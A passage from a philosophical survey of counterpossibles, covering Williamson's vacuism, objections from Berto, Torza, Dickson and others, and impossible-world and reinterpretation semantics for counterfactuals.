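The argument does not directly cover the suppositions about gold or whales, since supposing that a whale is a fish breaks no law of logic. A philosopher could therefore hold that contradictions counterfactually imply everything while other impossibilities do not. Williamson observes that few non-vacuists take this position, because counterfactuals whose suppositions contradict logic can also sound false at first. One example is "If not everything were identical to itself, everything would be identical to itself."

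Given Williamson's account of necessity, closure means that the other impossible suppositions also imply everything. In *Does Williamson’s Suppositional Heuristic Have a Problem with Counterpossibles?* (2026), Torza gives a short proof from the idea that a necessary truth would have been true whatever had been the case. If A is impossible, then not-A is necessary, so not-A would have been true even if A had been. By reflexivity, A would have been true as well. Everything follows from A and not-A together, so by closure everything would have been true if A had been.

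A non-vacuist has to give up reflexivity, closure or the classical rule that contradictions imply everything. Berto and colleagues give up closure. They think it wrong to say that if 2 were both equal and not equal to 3, it would be raining and not raining, and they built their theory so that they could deny this. They keep closure for every possible supposition, so the inferences about matches and falling rocks still hold.

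Those who deny that an impossible supposition implies everything can also keep a version of Williamson's equivalence between necessity and a counterfactual. They replace the ordinary contradiction with a special sentence, stipulated to be true at every impossible world and at no possible one. A is then necessary exactly when this sentence would have been true if A had been false, without implying that everything else would have been true too. The special sentence means roughly that something impossible is the case, so a thinker needs some knowledge of what is impossible to apply it. Berto and colleagues reply that Williamson also needs such knowledge, since he has to know that contradictions cannot be true. But knowing this about contradictions requires much less than recognising an impossible world whenever one comes up.

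Williamson regards the restriction on closure as a messy repair to a simple and strong theory, yet he has to restrict closure himself for languages that contain "actually". The sentence "it is raining but it is not actually raining" is false at whichever world we treat as actual, so in one standard sense logic rules it out. Closure and reflexivity would then imply that if it had rained without actually raining, a contradiction would have been true. But on a dry day it could have rained. It would then have rained without actually raining, because "actually" still refers to the dry world, and no contradiction would have been true.

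So an exception to closure is not a fault in itself. Williamson's exception has a motive independent of vacuism, because the same sentences break the rule that logical truths are necessary. Non-vacuists have to justify their own exception by showing that some counterpossibles are false.

### From 5 + 7 = 13 to 0 = 1

Someone answers "11" to the question "What is 5 + 7?" but mistakenly believes that he answered "13". We can compare two counterfactuals that he might utter:

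- If 5 + 7 were 13, I would have got that sum right.
- If 5 + 7 were 13, I would have got that sum wrong.

The first seems false and the second true, since he answered 11, not 13. Williamson replies that we can't maintain this verdict once we think the supposition through. *Against Vacuism* (Dickson 2022) follows Brogaard and Salerno in setting out the steps that Williamson leaves implicit.

1. If 5 + 7 were 13, then 5 + 6 would be 12, because adding one less gives a total that is one less.
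2. By the same reasoning 5 + 5 would be 11, and so on down to 5 + (−4), which would be 2.
3. After twelve subtractions in all, 5 + (−5) would be 1.
4. But 5 + (−5) is 0, so 0 would be 1.
5. The speaker gave 0 right answers. If 0 were 1, he would have given 1 right answer, and so he would have got the sum right.

Both counterfactuals are then true, as vacuism requires. The supposition was only that 5 + 7 is 13, but the argument also relies on the rule that taking one from an addend takes one from the total, on the fact that 5 + (−5) is 0, and on the link between counting right answers and being right. Berto and colleagues point out that the case for "wrong" only needs to keep the question, the answer "11" and the fact that 11 is not 13. The case for "right" needs all of this and the further facts about arithmetic.

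Those further facts together imply that 5 + 7 = 12, which the supposition denies. If we start from 5 + (−5) = 0 and add one to both sides twelve times, we get 5 + 7 = 12. Anyone who keeps both the starting point and the rule for adding one should therefore expect a contradiction. Berto and colleagues say that to suppose that 5 + 7 is 13 is to suppose that addition works differently, so without some special reason we should not expect that rule to survive. They accuse Williamson of assuming what is in dispute when he keeps every necessary truth fixed.

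Williamson's answer comes from ordinary mathematics. Mathematicians often show that something is impossible by supposing it and deriving an absurdity (reductio ad absurdum). A variant of Euclid's proof that there is no largest prime works this way. Suppose that p were the largest prime, and let p! be the product of the whole numbers from 1 to p.

- p! + 1 would be prime. Every prime would be no larger than p and would therefore divide p!, so it would leave a remainder of 1 when divided into p! + 1.
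- p! + 1 would be composite (not prime), because it is larger than p, and p was the largest prime.

By closure, if p were the largest prime, p! + 1 would be both prime and composite, so there is no largest prime. These counterfactuals all have an impossible antecedent, and they should all be true, since sound mathematics supports them. Brogaard and Salerno reject the step from 5 + 7 = 13 to 5 + 6 = 12 because Williamson has not shown that the closest impossible world where the first equation holds is also one where the second does. Williamson replies that no mathematician has ever backed up a reductio by discussing which impossible worlds are closest, so the same objection would defeat Euclid's proof. He thinks the problem is general, because non-vacuists make counterpossibles false by appealing to worlds where some deductive consequences of a supposition fail, and a reductio consists of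 counterpossibles that trace those consequences.

Berto and colleagues accept the last step of the proof. If B would have been true had A been true, and B is false, then A is false, and this inference is valid in their semantics too. They need to explain only why the counterfactuals about p! + 1 are true. One explanation is that "if p were the largest prime" is just a way of stating an assumption, so the proof contains no real counterfactuals. The other is that the counterfactuals are true in context, because people working through a proof in standard arithmetic hold fixed the facts about addition and division. In a discussion of finitism, here the idea that the numbers come to an end, a speaker could truly say that one of the primes would be the largest if the numbers stopped somewhere, because nobody there would hold fixed that every number has a successor.

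Williamson is suspicious of both explanations. If mathematicians and logicians, who are unusually precise speakers, mistake loose talk for strict talk when they state a reductio, then non-vacuists also need a theory of error and have little reason to object when vacuists offer one. He agrees that context settles whether Caesar in Korea would have used catapults or nuclear weapons, but finds it striking that "p! + 1 would be both prime and composite" remains convincing. The absurd conclusion makes it obvious that standard arithmetic cannot accommodate the supposition, so if context could let us set standard arithmetic aside, we would expect it to do so here. He concludes that context can change how we rank worlds but not which worlds there are to rank.

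This point about ranking would be decisive if we knew that counterfactuals concern only possible worlds, but the two sides dispute this. The conclusion remains convincing, which is better evidence for Williamson, but this is easily explained by the fact that the listener has just followed a proof that used ordinary arithmetic at every line. The example of the wrong answer does not begin with a proof, and most people's first thought in that case is that the sum would still have been wrong.

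Dickson explains the same difference through two uses of counterfactuals. A detective tests the supposition that the victim was shot against everything else she knows. She reasons that a shooting would have left gunshot residue on the body, finds none, and concludes that there was no shooting. A cyclist who is late because of a burst tyre says, "If I had driven to work, I wouldn't have been late." He already knows that he did not drive. To work out what driving would have led to, he sets aside the fact that he cycled. If he kept that fact, he would only prove that he had cycled. On Dickson's view, Williamson tests the claim that 5 + 7 is 13 and rightly finds it false, but never supposes it in the cyclist's sense.

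Dickson adds that non-vacuists can accept every line of Euclid's proof, and even of Williamson's subtraction, as true because mathematical reasoning leads to it, not because the antecedent is impossible. Vacuism also makes it true that if there were a largest prime p, then p! + 1 would be an infinite set, which Dickson expects mathematicians to call false. A vacuist can answer that once we have derived that p! + 1 is both prime and composite, classical logic lets us derive that it is an infinite set too. Mathematicians who would call the claim false are presumably not thinking of that derivation. But this answer relies on closure, which the example of p! + 1 was supposed to support.

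### Hesperus and Phosphorus

"Hesperus" and "Phosphorus" are both names of the planet Venus. Suppose the Moon would explode if Hesperus did. Then it would also explode if Phosphorus did, since the two explosions are the same event. Williamson argues that, in general, exchanging two names for one thing does not affect the truth of a counterfactual. He compares counterfactuals with physical chances. An astronomer who does not know that Hesperus and Phosphorus are one planet can be more confident that Hesperus will explode tonight than that Phosphorus will, because confidence depends on how we represent the planet. But the two explosions cannot have different chances, because chances, like counterfactuals, depend on the planet itself.

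Reflexivity gives us "if Hesperus had not been Phosphorus, Hesperus would not have been Phosphorus". If we may exchange the names, it follows that Phosphorus would not have been Phosphorus, which is a contradiction. Williamson applies this to a theory that holds that a mental event is distinct from a physical event when they are in fact the same event. Opponents who use counterpossibles to describe how things would be if the theory were true would have to say that the events would be both distinct and identical. That defeats a main purpose of non-vacuism, which was to let people reason about an impossible theory without making it imply everything. With closure, every consequent then follows, whereas without it the exchange of names produces only particular contradictions.

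Berto and colleagues deny that names for the same thing can always be exchanged within counterfactuals. They think it false that if Hesperus had not been Phosphorus, Phosphorus would not have been Phosphorus. Similarly, they say that if the Morning Star were not the Evening Star, modern astronomy would be badly mistaken, but if the Morning Star were not the Morning Star, modern logic would be. Williamson had defended the exchange with a plainly good inference: if the rocket had continued on its course, it would have hit Hesperus, so it would have hit Phosphorus. Berto and colleagues think this inference is good only because the rocket could have continued, so we need to consider only possible worlds, where names for the same thing are interchangeable.

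This means that names behave one way when the antecedent is possible and another way when it is not, a hybrid Williamson had already called implausible. Berto and colleagues answer that a construction can be sensitive to more than what is possible without being about anyone's representations, and they cite claims about grounding (what holds in virtue of what). The reply is incomplete because, as Williamson had pointed out in a note, a construction might treat necessarily equivalent sentences differently when their structures differ and still treat "Hesperus" and "Phosphorus" alike. Examples of sensitivity to structure therefore do not show that counterfactuals can treat two names for one planet differently. To show that, non-vacuists have to rely on their judgments about the Morning Star, or on the thought that an impossible world may be one where Venus is not itself.

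Williamson presses the difficulty further with the synonyms "furze" and "gorse", two names for one shrub. "If this were furze but not gorse, it would be furze but not gorse" is trivially true. Replacing the last word with "furze" turns the consequent into "it would be furze but not furze", which a theory with impossible worlds will usually make false. If the meaning of a sentence is built from the meanings of its words, "furze" and "gorse" then cannot have the same meaning, and the same reasoning applies to any other pair of synonyms. In effect, the truth of a counterfactual comes to depend on how its words are spelled, as it does with quotation.

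### Why a true counterpossible can be informative

Critics often object that if all counterpossibles are true, none of them can inform us of anything. Williamson considers a version of this objection about Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles needed a long and famous proof to establish it. On vacuism the following is true:

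- If Fermat's Last Theorem were false, 2 + 2 would be 5.

One objection to counting "If Fermat's Last Theorem were false, 2 + 2 would be 5" as true is that Wiles could then have proved the theorem by writing that sentence down and observing that 2 + 2 is not 5. Williamson agrees that this would have proved nothing, but not that the sentence is false. A line in a proof must be not only true but also an axiom, an earlier result or a step that experts can see follows. Before Wiles's proof, nobody could rely on the sentence, because establishing it depends on the theorem itself. "Every counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem is a number identical to both 2 + 2 and 5" is also true, since there are no counterexamples, but it would have been no more use to Wiles.

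Williamson's objector has shown that the sentence is not trivial, since a trivial truth could appear in any proof. A counterpossible can also teach us something. Suppose someone is unsure whether Plato and Socrates were the same man, and a friend he trusts tells him that if they had been, 2 + 2 would have been 5. He knows that 2 + 2 could not have been 5, so he can infer that Plato could not have been Socrates.

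Contingent sentences that are true at the same possible worlds can also differ in the information they convey, as Williamson (2025) notes in *Reflecting on One's Own Philosophical Practice*. Someone who is bad at multiplication may count the tiles along the sides of a square floor and know that there are 17² tiles without knowing that there are 289. The number of tiles could easily have been different, so both sentences are contingent. What we learn from a sentence therefore depends on how it presents the facts, and a theory on which all counterpossibles are true can allow for this.

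This defence does not help an agent that has to choose. The listener in the Plato example learns that the supposition was impossible. If the van's program is told that f(91) = "tunnel" would make 2 + 2 equal 5, it may similarly infer that it does not return "tunnel" for 91. This gives it no information about whether the tunnel would have been quicker.

Vacuists can also explain why some true counterpossibles are misleading. "If Hobbes had squared the circle, he would have become Lord Chancellor" suggests a political connection that did not exist, and a speaker who knows only that the circle cannot be squared should say that instead.

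Nina Emery and Christopher Hill, whose discussion Dickson reports, extend this idea by comparing "if Obama had had different parents, he would have had different DNA" with "if Obama had had different parents, he would have been two inches tall". On their account, a vacuist can say that both are true but only the first is worth asserting, because it points to the fact that Obama's parents caused him to have the DNA he has.

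Dickson, following Sendlak, objects that we could treat ordinary counterfactuals the same way. We could say that "if Columbus had reached the place he was planning to reach, he would have arrived in India" is worth asserting because it points to his plan, and that its opposite is also true but not worth asserting. Nobody wants to say this about Columbus, so facts about assertion cannot establish vacuism. A vacuist with other arguments for the view can still use these facts to explain why some counterfactuals with impossible suppositions seem false. Williamson himself doubts that they explain enough. It still sounds wrong to say that the sick children would have cared about Hobbes, even if the speaker adds that he does not mean to imply that they had heard of him.

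### Williamson's theory of the error

Williamson therefore looks for the mistake in how we judge conditionals. He holds that we normally suppose the antecedent, judge the consequent under that supposition, and then judge the whole conditional the same way. He calls this the suppositional procedure. In the Hobbes case, we imagine Hobbes doing geometry in his room and ask whether children in South America would have cared. We answer no, so we reject the conditional. We do this without considering that squaring the circle is impossible, and we could have imagined a genuine construction in much the same way.

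A simpler rule follows from this procedure. If we accept one of A □→ B and A □→ not-B, we reject the other. The rule is safe when A is possible, but when A is impossible, both counterfactuals are true according to vacuism, so the rule leads us to reject a truth. Williamson calls such a rule a heuristic, a quick method that is reliable in most cases but not all.

His example about the number 289 shows how the mistake could arise. "If 289 were divisible by 3, 290 would be too" sounds false, because the number after a multiple of 3 is never a multiple of 3. But 288 is a multiple of 3, so if 289 were too, their difference, 1, would be divisible by 3, and so would 289 + 1, which is 290. The supposition and ordinary arithmetic therefore imply both that 290 is not divisible by 3 and that it is. We reject the second conclusion because we reach the first sooner and stop looking.

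Something similar happens with "every dolphin in Oxford has arms and legs". It sounds false, but in modern logic it is true if there are no dolphins in Oxford. To deny it, we would have to say that there is a dolphin in Oxford that lacks arms and legs. Logicians have learned to overrule their first reaction to such sentences, and Williamson thinks we should do the same with counterpossibles.

Berto and colleagues call the heuristic ad hoc because, they say, the only evidence for it is the judgments it is supposed to explain away. That is too strong, since Williamson cites psychological studies in which people treat conditionals with the same antecedent and opposite consequents as inconsistent. But the studies show only that people use the heuristic, and a non-vacuist can say they are right to use it.

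Their counterexamples are stronger. "If it were raining and not raining, it would be raining" and "if it were raining and not raining, it would not be raining" both seem true, although the rule forbids accepting both. If the consequents are instead "it would be Tuesday" and "it would not be Tuesday", both conditionals seem false, and the rule cannot explain this because under it we reject one only after accepting the other. Williamson himself uses the first pair to show that even non-vacuists must treat the rule as fallible. He could explain the second pair by the broader procedure, since neither consequent emerges when we develop the supposition. Berto and colleagues also find it implausible that we judge "the children would have cared" by first judging its opposite. Williamson's paper allows us to judge it directly, by rejecting the consequent within the supposition and then rejecting the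 conditional. But we judge ordinary counterfactuals correctly this way, so only the arguments for vacuism give us a reason to call the result an error.

Berto and colleagues also dispute the lesson drawn from the dolphin example. Medieval logicians such as Ockham and Buridan held that "every P is Q" implies "some P is Q", so they counted "every P is Q" as false whenever there are no Ps. They did so because of a precise theory, not because of a heuristic that leads people to reject one sentence of a pair only after accepting the other.

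In his book *Suppose and Tell* (2020), Williamson applied the suppositional procedure to conditionals in general and argued that the indicative "if" is false only when its antecedent is true and its consequent false. According to Dickson, Williamson accepts both "if the Bible is to be believed, there are angels" and "if the Bible is to be believed, there are no angels" in that book. Nolan's *Conditionals, Supposition, and Euthyphro* (2022) develops the reverse explanation, in which the conditionals we already accept guide us in working out what follows from a supposition. If that is right, the close match between supposing and judging conditionals does not show that a heuristic produces the judgments.

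### Torza's objection

The heuristic also creates a problem for Williamson's account of how we know what is necessary. Torza combines it with the definition of a necessary truth as one that would have been true whatever had been the case, and applies both to the necessary truth that Hesperus is Phosphorus.

1. To judge that this is necessary, we must accept that Hesperus would have been Phosphorus under every supposition, including the supposition that it was not.
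2. Under that supposition, we accept that Hesperus is not Phosphorus, because that is what we have supposed.
3. We therefore reject "Hesperus is Phosphorus" under the same supposition, since the two are inconsistent.
4. By the suppositional procedure, we reject "if Hesperus had not been Phosphorus, Hesperus would have been Phosphorus".
5. We have found a supposition under which the identity fails, so we judge that it is not necessary.

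The same steps apply to any necessary truth, so we would judge everything to be contingent. Defining necessity by a contradiction does not help, because we would not accept the contradiction under any supposition. People do judge some things to be necessary, so Torza concludes that at least one assumption is wrong. Denying vacuism would not remove the problem, since the steps use neither vacuism nor closure.

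Torza blames the assumption, needed at step 3, that we reject inconsistent pairs under *every* supposition. If we suppose that a figure is a round square, we accept both that it is round and that it is square. He proposes that we reject inconsistent pairs only when the supposition is consistent. We can then accept opposite consequents under an impossible supposition, as vacuism requires, and we need not misjudge counterpossibles when we use the suppositional procedure.

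Williamson had a different response, that we can suppress the heuristic. He thinks we do this when we ask whether something could have been the case, because we then keep searching after the first answer and let contradictions appear. He therefore sees reflection as correcting a faulty default, whereas Torza doesn't think the default is faulty.

Whether Torza's repair works depends on what "consistent" means. "Hesperus is not Phosphorus" breaks no law of logic, so if "consistent" means only logically consistent, the weaker rule still applies to it and the puzzle remains. If a consistent supposition is one that could have been true, the rule gives the right result, but we can follow it only if we are already sensitive to what is possible, and that sensitivity is what Williamson hoped to explain. Read this way, the rule also doesn't explain why people reject the claim that the sick children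 would have cared about Hobbes. To explain that, Torza would have to add that people treat squaring the circle as consistent because its impossibility does not occur to them.

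## Impossible worlds and reinterpreted words

A counterpossible can be false only if its antecedent is true somewhere that its consequent is false. The antecedent isn't true in any possible world, so non-vacuists need another way to evaluate the sentence. Most of them add impossible worlds, which represent ways things could not have been, and rank these by how well they preserve the facts that matter in the conversation. The philosophers Alexander Kocurek and Ethan Jerzak instead keep only possible worlds and let the words of the sentence change their meaning.

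### Adding worlds to the ordering

The revision to the closest-worlds account is small. In the version Kocurek describes, A □→ B is true if and only if B is true at all the closest worlds, possible or impossible, where A is true. Most metaphysicians who use impossible worlds treat them as abstract objects, such as sets of sentences. A set can contain the sentence "Hobbes squared the circle" without anyone having squared it. Lewis rejected impossible worlds because he thought other worlds are as real as ours, so an impossible world would be a place where something impossible really happens.

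Sometimes there is no closest world where the supposition is true. *Remarks on counterpossibles* (Brogaard and Salerno, 2013) gives the example of a drinker whose blood alcohol is exactly at the legal limit for driving. If she had drunk any more, she would have been over the limit. But for every world where she drinks a little more than she did, there is a closer one where the extra amount is smaller. Bjerring's *On Counterpossibles* therefore adapts Lewis's more careful wording. A □→ B is true if and only if some world where A and B are both true is closer than any world where A is true and B is false. The simpler wording is enough for the examples below.

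Berto and colleagues define truth differently at possible and impossible worlds. At a possible world, "B and C" is true exactly when B and C are both true, and "not-B" is true exactly when B is not. At an impossible world these rules don't apply, and the model directly assigns "true" or "false" to every sentence, however complex. So for any collection of sentences and any sentence outside it, there can be an impossible world where every sentence in the collection is true and the one outside it is false. An argument counts as valid if it preserves truth at all possible worlds, so "and", "or" and "not" keep their classical logic outside counterfactuals.

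An example shows how closure fails. Let A be the supposition that the rule for inferring B from "B and C" has failed in every instance. Suppose that at the only closest world where A is true, the model assigns "true" to "Priya and Quinn are both sad" and "false" to "Priya is sad". Then "If A were true, Priya and Quinn would both be sad" is true, but "If A were true, Priya would be sad" is false. Kocurek uses this example to show that the failure has some intuitive support. Anyone who infers "Priya would be sad" from "both would be sad" relies on the rule they are supposing has failed.

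Brogaard and Salerno let impossible worlds break any law of logic. They reject the option of replacing classical logic with a weaker logic, L, in which contradictions do not imply everything, and making every world obey L. Following Nolan, they object that we can also suppose that L is not the correct logic. If every world obeys L, the theorems of L are valid at every world, so "If L were not the correct logic, all and only the theorems of L would be valid" could never be false, which is absurd. The objection applies to any single choice of L.

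Other non-vacuists keep classical logic fixed and let only other necessary truths fail. Kocurek notes that Rohan French, Patrick Girard and David Ripley leave logically impossible worlds out of their models. Ferreira (2018), in *The Problem of Counterpossibles*, considers the same restriction in developing a moderate form of non-vacuism. At the worlds that remain, water can be hydrogen peroxide, but it cannot be both raining and not raining. Closure therefore survives, but every counterfactual with a contradictory antecedent counts as true. The van's program can return "tunnel" for order number 91 at one of these worlds only if 7 × 13 = 91, or some other premise that helps to imply "bridge", is false there. The restriction to classical logic does not determine which premise should be false.

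### The Strangeness of Impossibility Condition

Once possible and impossible worlds share an ordering, we have to decide whether they can be mixed. Nolan discussed a constraint on which they cannot:

- **Strangeness of Impossibility Condition:** every possible world is closer to the actual world than any impossible world is.

The condition is equivalent to the claim that if A is possible and B is necessary, then B would be true if A were. Necessary truths, including those of arithmetic and the fact that gold has atomic number 79, therefore stay fixed under every supposition that could have been true. This is weaker than Williamson's position, on which they also stay fixed under impossible suppositions.

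The condition keeps impossible worlds out of the evaluation of any counterfactual whose antecedent is possible. This is how Berto and colleagues preserve closure and the exchange of names for such counterfactuals. The condition also guarantees the principle POSSIBILITY, which Williamson relied on for his equivalence between necessity and a counterfactual. Without the condition, suppositions about a match or a falling rock might lead to a world where logic fails, and non-vacuists would have to explain why such suppositions do not.

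As a claim about resemblance, however, the condition is surprising. It implies that a possible world containing only a few hydrogen atoms is closer to ours than an impossible world that differs only in Hobbes's secret success. Berto and colleagues admit that the condition is contentious if we think in terms of closeness, but they find it natural if we ask which worlds are the same as ours, other things being equal, except that A is true. When A is possible, we would expect such a world to be possible too. Boris Kment, in *Replies to Sullivan and Lange*, places possible and impossible worlds in one ordering by weighing their different similarities to the actual world. Kocurek lists Kment among those who accept the condition and Nolan among those who reject it.

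One supposed counterexample concerns modal realism, Lewis's belief that other worlds are as real as ours. It assumes that modal realism is necessarily false and uses the counterfactual "If Lewis were right about the nature of possible worlds, modal realism would be false." The antecedent is possible, because Lewis might have rejected modal realism and so been right. The consequent is necessary. The condition therefore implies that the counterfactual is true, but on a natural reading it is false, because we hold fixed what Lewis actually believed. A defender can reply that the antecedent is ambiguous. If it means that Lewis's actual views were right, it is impossible and the condition does not apply. If it means that he was right whatever his views were, the counterfactual seems true.

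David Vander Laan's example, which Kocurek also reports, is harder to explain this way. A graduate student writes a program that searches for a contradiction in Peano Arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, and prints "Contradiction!" if it finds one. Assume that the axioms are consistent, and so necessarily consistent. "If this program were to print 'Contradiction!', Peano Arithmetic would be consistent" sounds false. Yet the condition makes it true, because the antecedent is possible (the computer could malfunction) and the consequent is necessary. We seem to hold fixed that the computer works properly, even though this takes us to an impossible world. "This program" unambiguously refers to the code the student actually wrote.

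A defender could still say that the speaker has a longer antecedent in mind, namely that the program prints the word while running properly. That antecedent is impossible, so the condition allows the counterfactual to be false. But this reply makes the condition less useful, because whether it applies now depends on which background facts we have already added to the antecedent. Part of the reason we wanted an ordering was to work out which background facts to keep.

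Suppositions about an agent's own output have the same structure. Under the Strangeness of Impossibility Condition, supposing that the van's computer had printed "tunnel" leads only to possible worlds, such as those with a hardware fault or another program installed. An agent that remains certain that its computer runs f without error will instead arrive at an impossible world, where f(91) = "tunnel". Kocurek points out that one way of stating functional decision theory relies on this certainty. The agent considers what would happen if its decision algorithm chose a different action, while remaining certain that the algorithm is the one it actually has. This violates the condition.

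### Brogaard and Salerno's ordering

The condition ranks possible worlds as closer than impossible ones but does not rank the impossible ones among themselves. Nolan held that some impossible worlds resemble ours more than others do. A world exactly like ours except for Hobbes's secret success is much closer than the "explosion" world, where every sentence is true. Brogaard and Salerno try to turn such comparisons into a definition of closeness.

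They first test the idea that a world is closer if more of its sentences are actually true. In one world where water is not H₂O, it is some other compound, XYZ. In another, water both is and is not H₂O. The second world contains an extra truth, so it is closer, which implies that if water had not been H₂O, it would have been H₂O. Penalising contradictions removes this result, but a similar problem remains. The XYZ world and a world where water is a monkey instead of H₂O are both free of formal contradictions and contain equally many falsehoods, so they are equally close. It is then false that if water had not been H₂O, it would not have been a monkey.

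Their own definition compares impossible worlds in two steps:

1. The closer world is the one with fewer sentences that formally conflict with the background facts that the context holds fixed.
2. If two worlds tie at step 1, the closer one is the one that preserves more of the implications between sentences that are relevant and a priori for the speaker.

The second step deals with the monkey world. Anyone who understands the word "water" can tell without doing chemistry that water is not a monkey, so the monkey world breaks an implication that the XYZ world preserves. Brogaard and Salerno do not count logical truths as a priori by default. If they did, every supposition would imply the classical rule that contradictions imply everything, even the supposition that a logic without that rule is correct.

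Background facts come first because we already rely on them to judge ordinary counterfactuals. If we assume that nothing lies between John's tenth-floor window and the ground, we judge that he would be hurt if he jumped, but if we assume that he is too sensible to jump without a safety net, we judge that he would not be.

Constitutive facts can be in the background too. Brogaard and Salerno consider "if water had been XYZ and not H₂O, it would still have been H₂O". They accept that this is true when the participants in a conversation take for granted that water is H₂O and not XYZ, as they do in many philosophical conversations. As Williamson's rule requires, the speaker keeps the constitutive fact and arrives at a contradiction. But the contradiction does not make everything else true, because the closest worlds are not closed under classical logic. When the participants do not take the chemistry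 for granted, the same counterfactual is false.

Williamson doubts that counting sentences can give a useful measure of closeness, especially when each world contains infinitely many. Step 1 counts only the sentences that conflict with the background, so the force of his objection depends on whether there are infinitely many of those. Brogaard and Salerno's own examples do have infinitely many. Their monkey world contains "water is a monkey", the same sentence with two negations in front of it, the same sentence with four, and so on. If we add "the sea is jam" and its own series of doubled negations, the new world departs further from the facts. But both worlds have the same infinite number of conflicts, so they tie on Step 1.

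We could try to repair the definition by calling one world closer than another if it has only some of the other's conflicts. This ranks the monkey world closer than the world with both monkey and jam. But it does not rank two worlds that each contain a falsehood the other lacks, which will be the usual case. We could instead count only conflicts with a short list of sentences that the conversation makes relevant. The ranking then depends on how we write the list, because splitting one background fact into two can double the penalty for contradicting it.

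Williamson also asks how we should evaluate sentences with variables. A world that is a set of sentences may contain "Hesperus is bright" but not "Phosphorus is bright". If x stands for the planet with both names, the set does not determine whether "x is bright" is true there. Baras (2020), in *How Close Are Impossible Worlds?*, argues that the ordering also has unanticipated implications that lead to a counterintuitive result, and that a suggested revision has a surprising implication too.

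### Ranking three worlds for Hobbes

A small example with a short list of sentences avoids the problem of infinite counts. Hobbes secretly squares the circle at each of these worlds:

| World | Can anybody square a circle? | Do the sick children care? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | No |
| 2 | Yes | No |
| 3 | Yes and no | Yes and no |

World 3 is the explosion world, where every sentence and its negation are true. The antecedent is true at all three worlds, so we can leave it out of the count.

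Suppose a speaker holds fixed that nobody can square a circle and that the children do not care. World 1 conflicts with neither fact, World 2 conflicts with the first, and World 3 conflicts with both, so World 1 is closest. It is then true that if Hobbes had secretly squared the circle, the children would not have cared, and false that they would have. It is also true that nobody would have been able to square a circle, even though Hobbes would have just done so.

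In a conversation about what Hobbes's success would have meant for geometry, the speaker might stop holding the theorem fixed. Worlds 1 and 2 then tie with no conflicts, while World 3 has one. We break the tie by looking at implications. "Hobbes squared the circle" implies a priori that somebody can square a circle, and of the two, only World 2 preserves this implication, so it is now closest. The verdicts about the children stay the same, but it is now true that somebody would have been able to square a circle.

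The verdicts about the children change if we reverse the two steps and compare implications first. If the speaker is a geometer who also counts the theorem as a priori, then for her every supposition implies that nobody can square a circle. World 1 breaks the implication that somebody can, and World 2 breaks the implication that nobody can. World 3 is closest because everything is true there, so it preserves both. It is then true that the children would have cared and also true that they would not have cared, as vacuists say. Brogaard and Salerno avoid this result by comparing background facts first and by not treating theorems as a priori by default.

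In the first two rankings, the children remain indifferent because the speaker holds their indifference fixed. She presumably does so because she thinks Hobbes's secret success would have made no difference to them. But that is a counterfactual judgment, which is what the ordering was supposed to explain, so Goodman's circle remains. She could try to avoid the circle by holding fixed only that the children have never heard of Hobbes's geometry and that people do not care about things they have never heard of. These facts entail that the children do not care, but an impossible world can contain both facts and still contain "the children care", so she also needs some inferences to remain reliable there.

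### Bjerring's difficulty

It turns out to be hard to keep even a few inferences. Bjerring considers worlds that are maximal, which means that for every sentence A they contain A or not-A. Brogaard and Salerno's worlds are of this kind. He argues that if all impossible worlds are maximal and logically inconsistent, the revised semantics gives the wrong verdict on many counterpossibles. His starting point is a theorem that a set of sentences is consistent if it meets two conditions:

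- It contains A exactly when it does not contain not-A.
- It contains "A and B" exactly when it contains both A and B.

We can use the theorem to show what happens when a maximal, logically inconsistent world preserves some very easy inferences.

1. Suppose that the world preserves the inference from "A and B" to each of its parts, and the inference from the two parts to "A and B". It then meets the second condition.
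2. The world is inconsistent, so by the theorem it fails the first condition.
3. The world is maximal, so it never lacks both A and not-A. It can fail the first condition only by containing both, for some sentence A.
4. Suppose that it also preserves the inference from A to "A or C", and the inference from "A or C" and not-A to C. It then contains C, whatever C may be.

The explosion world is therefore the only world of this kind that preserves all of these elementary inferences. This causes trouble for suppositions about logic itself, such as the supposition that intuitionistic logic is correct. Intuitionistic logic rejects the law of excluded middle, the principle that "A or not-A" always holds, but accepts every inference in the list. If we represent this supposition with any maximal impossible world other than the explosion world, that world will break a rule that intuitionists accept.

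A theory can avoid choosing among the inferences by letting all of them fail at some impossible world, as the semantics of Berto and colleagues does. But if no inference is reliable under an impossible supposition, we cannot work out the supposition's consequences by reasoning. Suppose that the closest worlds where f(91) = "tunnel" contain the sentences "the van enters the tunnel at nine" and "the drive through takes twenty minutes". They need not contain "the van comes out at twenty past nine". A theorist can stipulate worlds that do contain it and an ordering that ranks them closer, but the agent then needs to know the ordering before it can conclude that the van comes out at twenty past nine.

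Bjerring considers two responses. The first, following Nolan, is to allow partial worlds, which contain neither A nor not-A for some sentences A. The second, which he finds more promising, is to require each impossible world to be closed under some non-classical logic. A world closed under intuitionistic logic can leave out both A and not-A, so line 3 of the argument no longer applies to it. Different worlds can also be closed under different logics, which avoids the objection to imposing a single weak logic L on all of them.

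This helps more with suppositions about logic than with those about arithmetic. If a world contains f(91) = "tunnel" together with the program's text and all the usual facts about 91, then f(91) = "bridge" follows even in intuitionistic logic, and so does everything else. In a logic that tolerates contradictions, not everything follows, but the world still contains both outputs, and an agent that wants to know how the tunnel would have worked out has to disregard the bridge. We have to remove some of the arithmetic to get a world with only one output.

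### Changing the interpretation instead of the world

Kocurek and Jerzak start from counterfactuals in which the meaning of a word seems to shift. In 2006, astronomers redefined "planet" to exclude Pluto because they did not want dozens of planets, and many other objects resemble Pluto. To explain the decision, someone might say, "If Pluto were a planet, dozens of other objects would also be planets." This sounds true if we imagine "planet" applying more widely, but false if we keep the present definition and imagine Pluto with physical traits that satisfy it, because changing Pluto would not change the other objects.

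To allow for both readings, Kocurek and Jerzak evaluate sentences at pairs. Each pair consists of an interpretation i, which gives the meanings of the words, and a possible world w. As Kocurek describes the method, we look for alternative pairs that make the antecedent true and check whether the consequent is true at them too:

- A □→ B is true at (i, w) if and only if B is true at every relevant alternative pair (j, v) where A is true.

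If we keep the interpretation fixed and vary only the world, no pair of world and interpretation makes an impossible antecedent true, so every counterpossible is true, as vacuists claim. If the interpretation can vary too, some counterpossibles are false. For the claim about Hobbes, we can take a possible world where he carries out some genuine construction in private and an interpretation on which "squared the circle" applies to it. The children do not care at that pair, so "the children would have cared" is false. "Gold lacks atomic number 79" is likewise true at a pair whose interpretation applies "gold" to some other yellow metal. The facts about circles and about the element with atomic number 79 stay the same in both cases, and only the usual connection between those facts and our words is given up.

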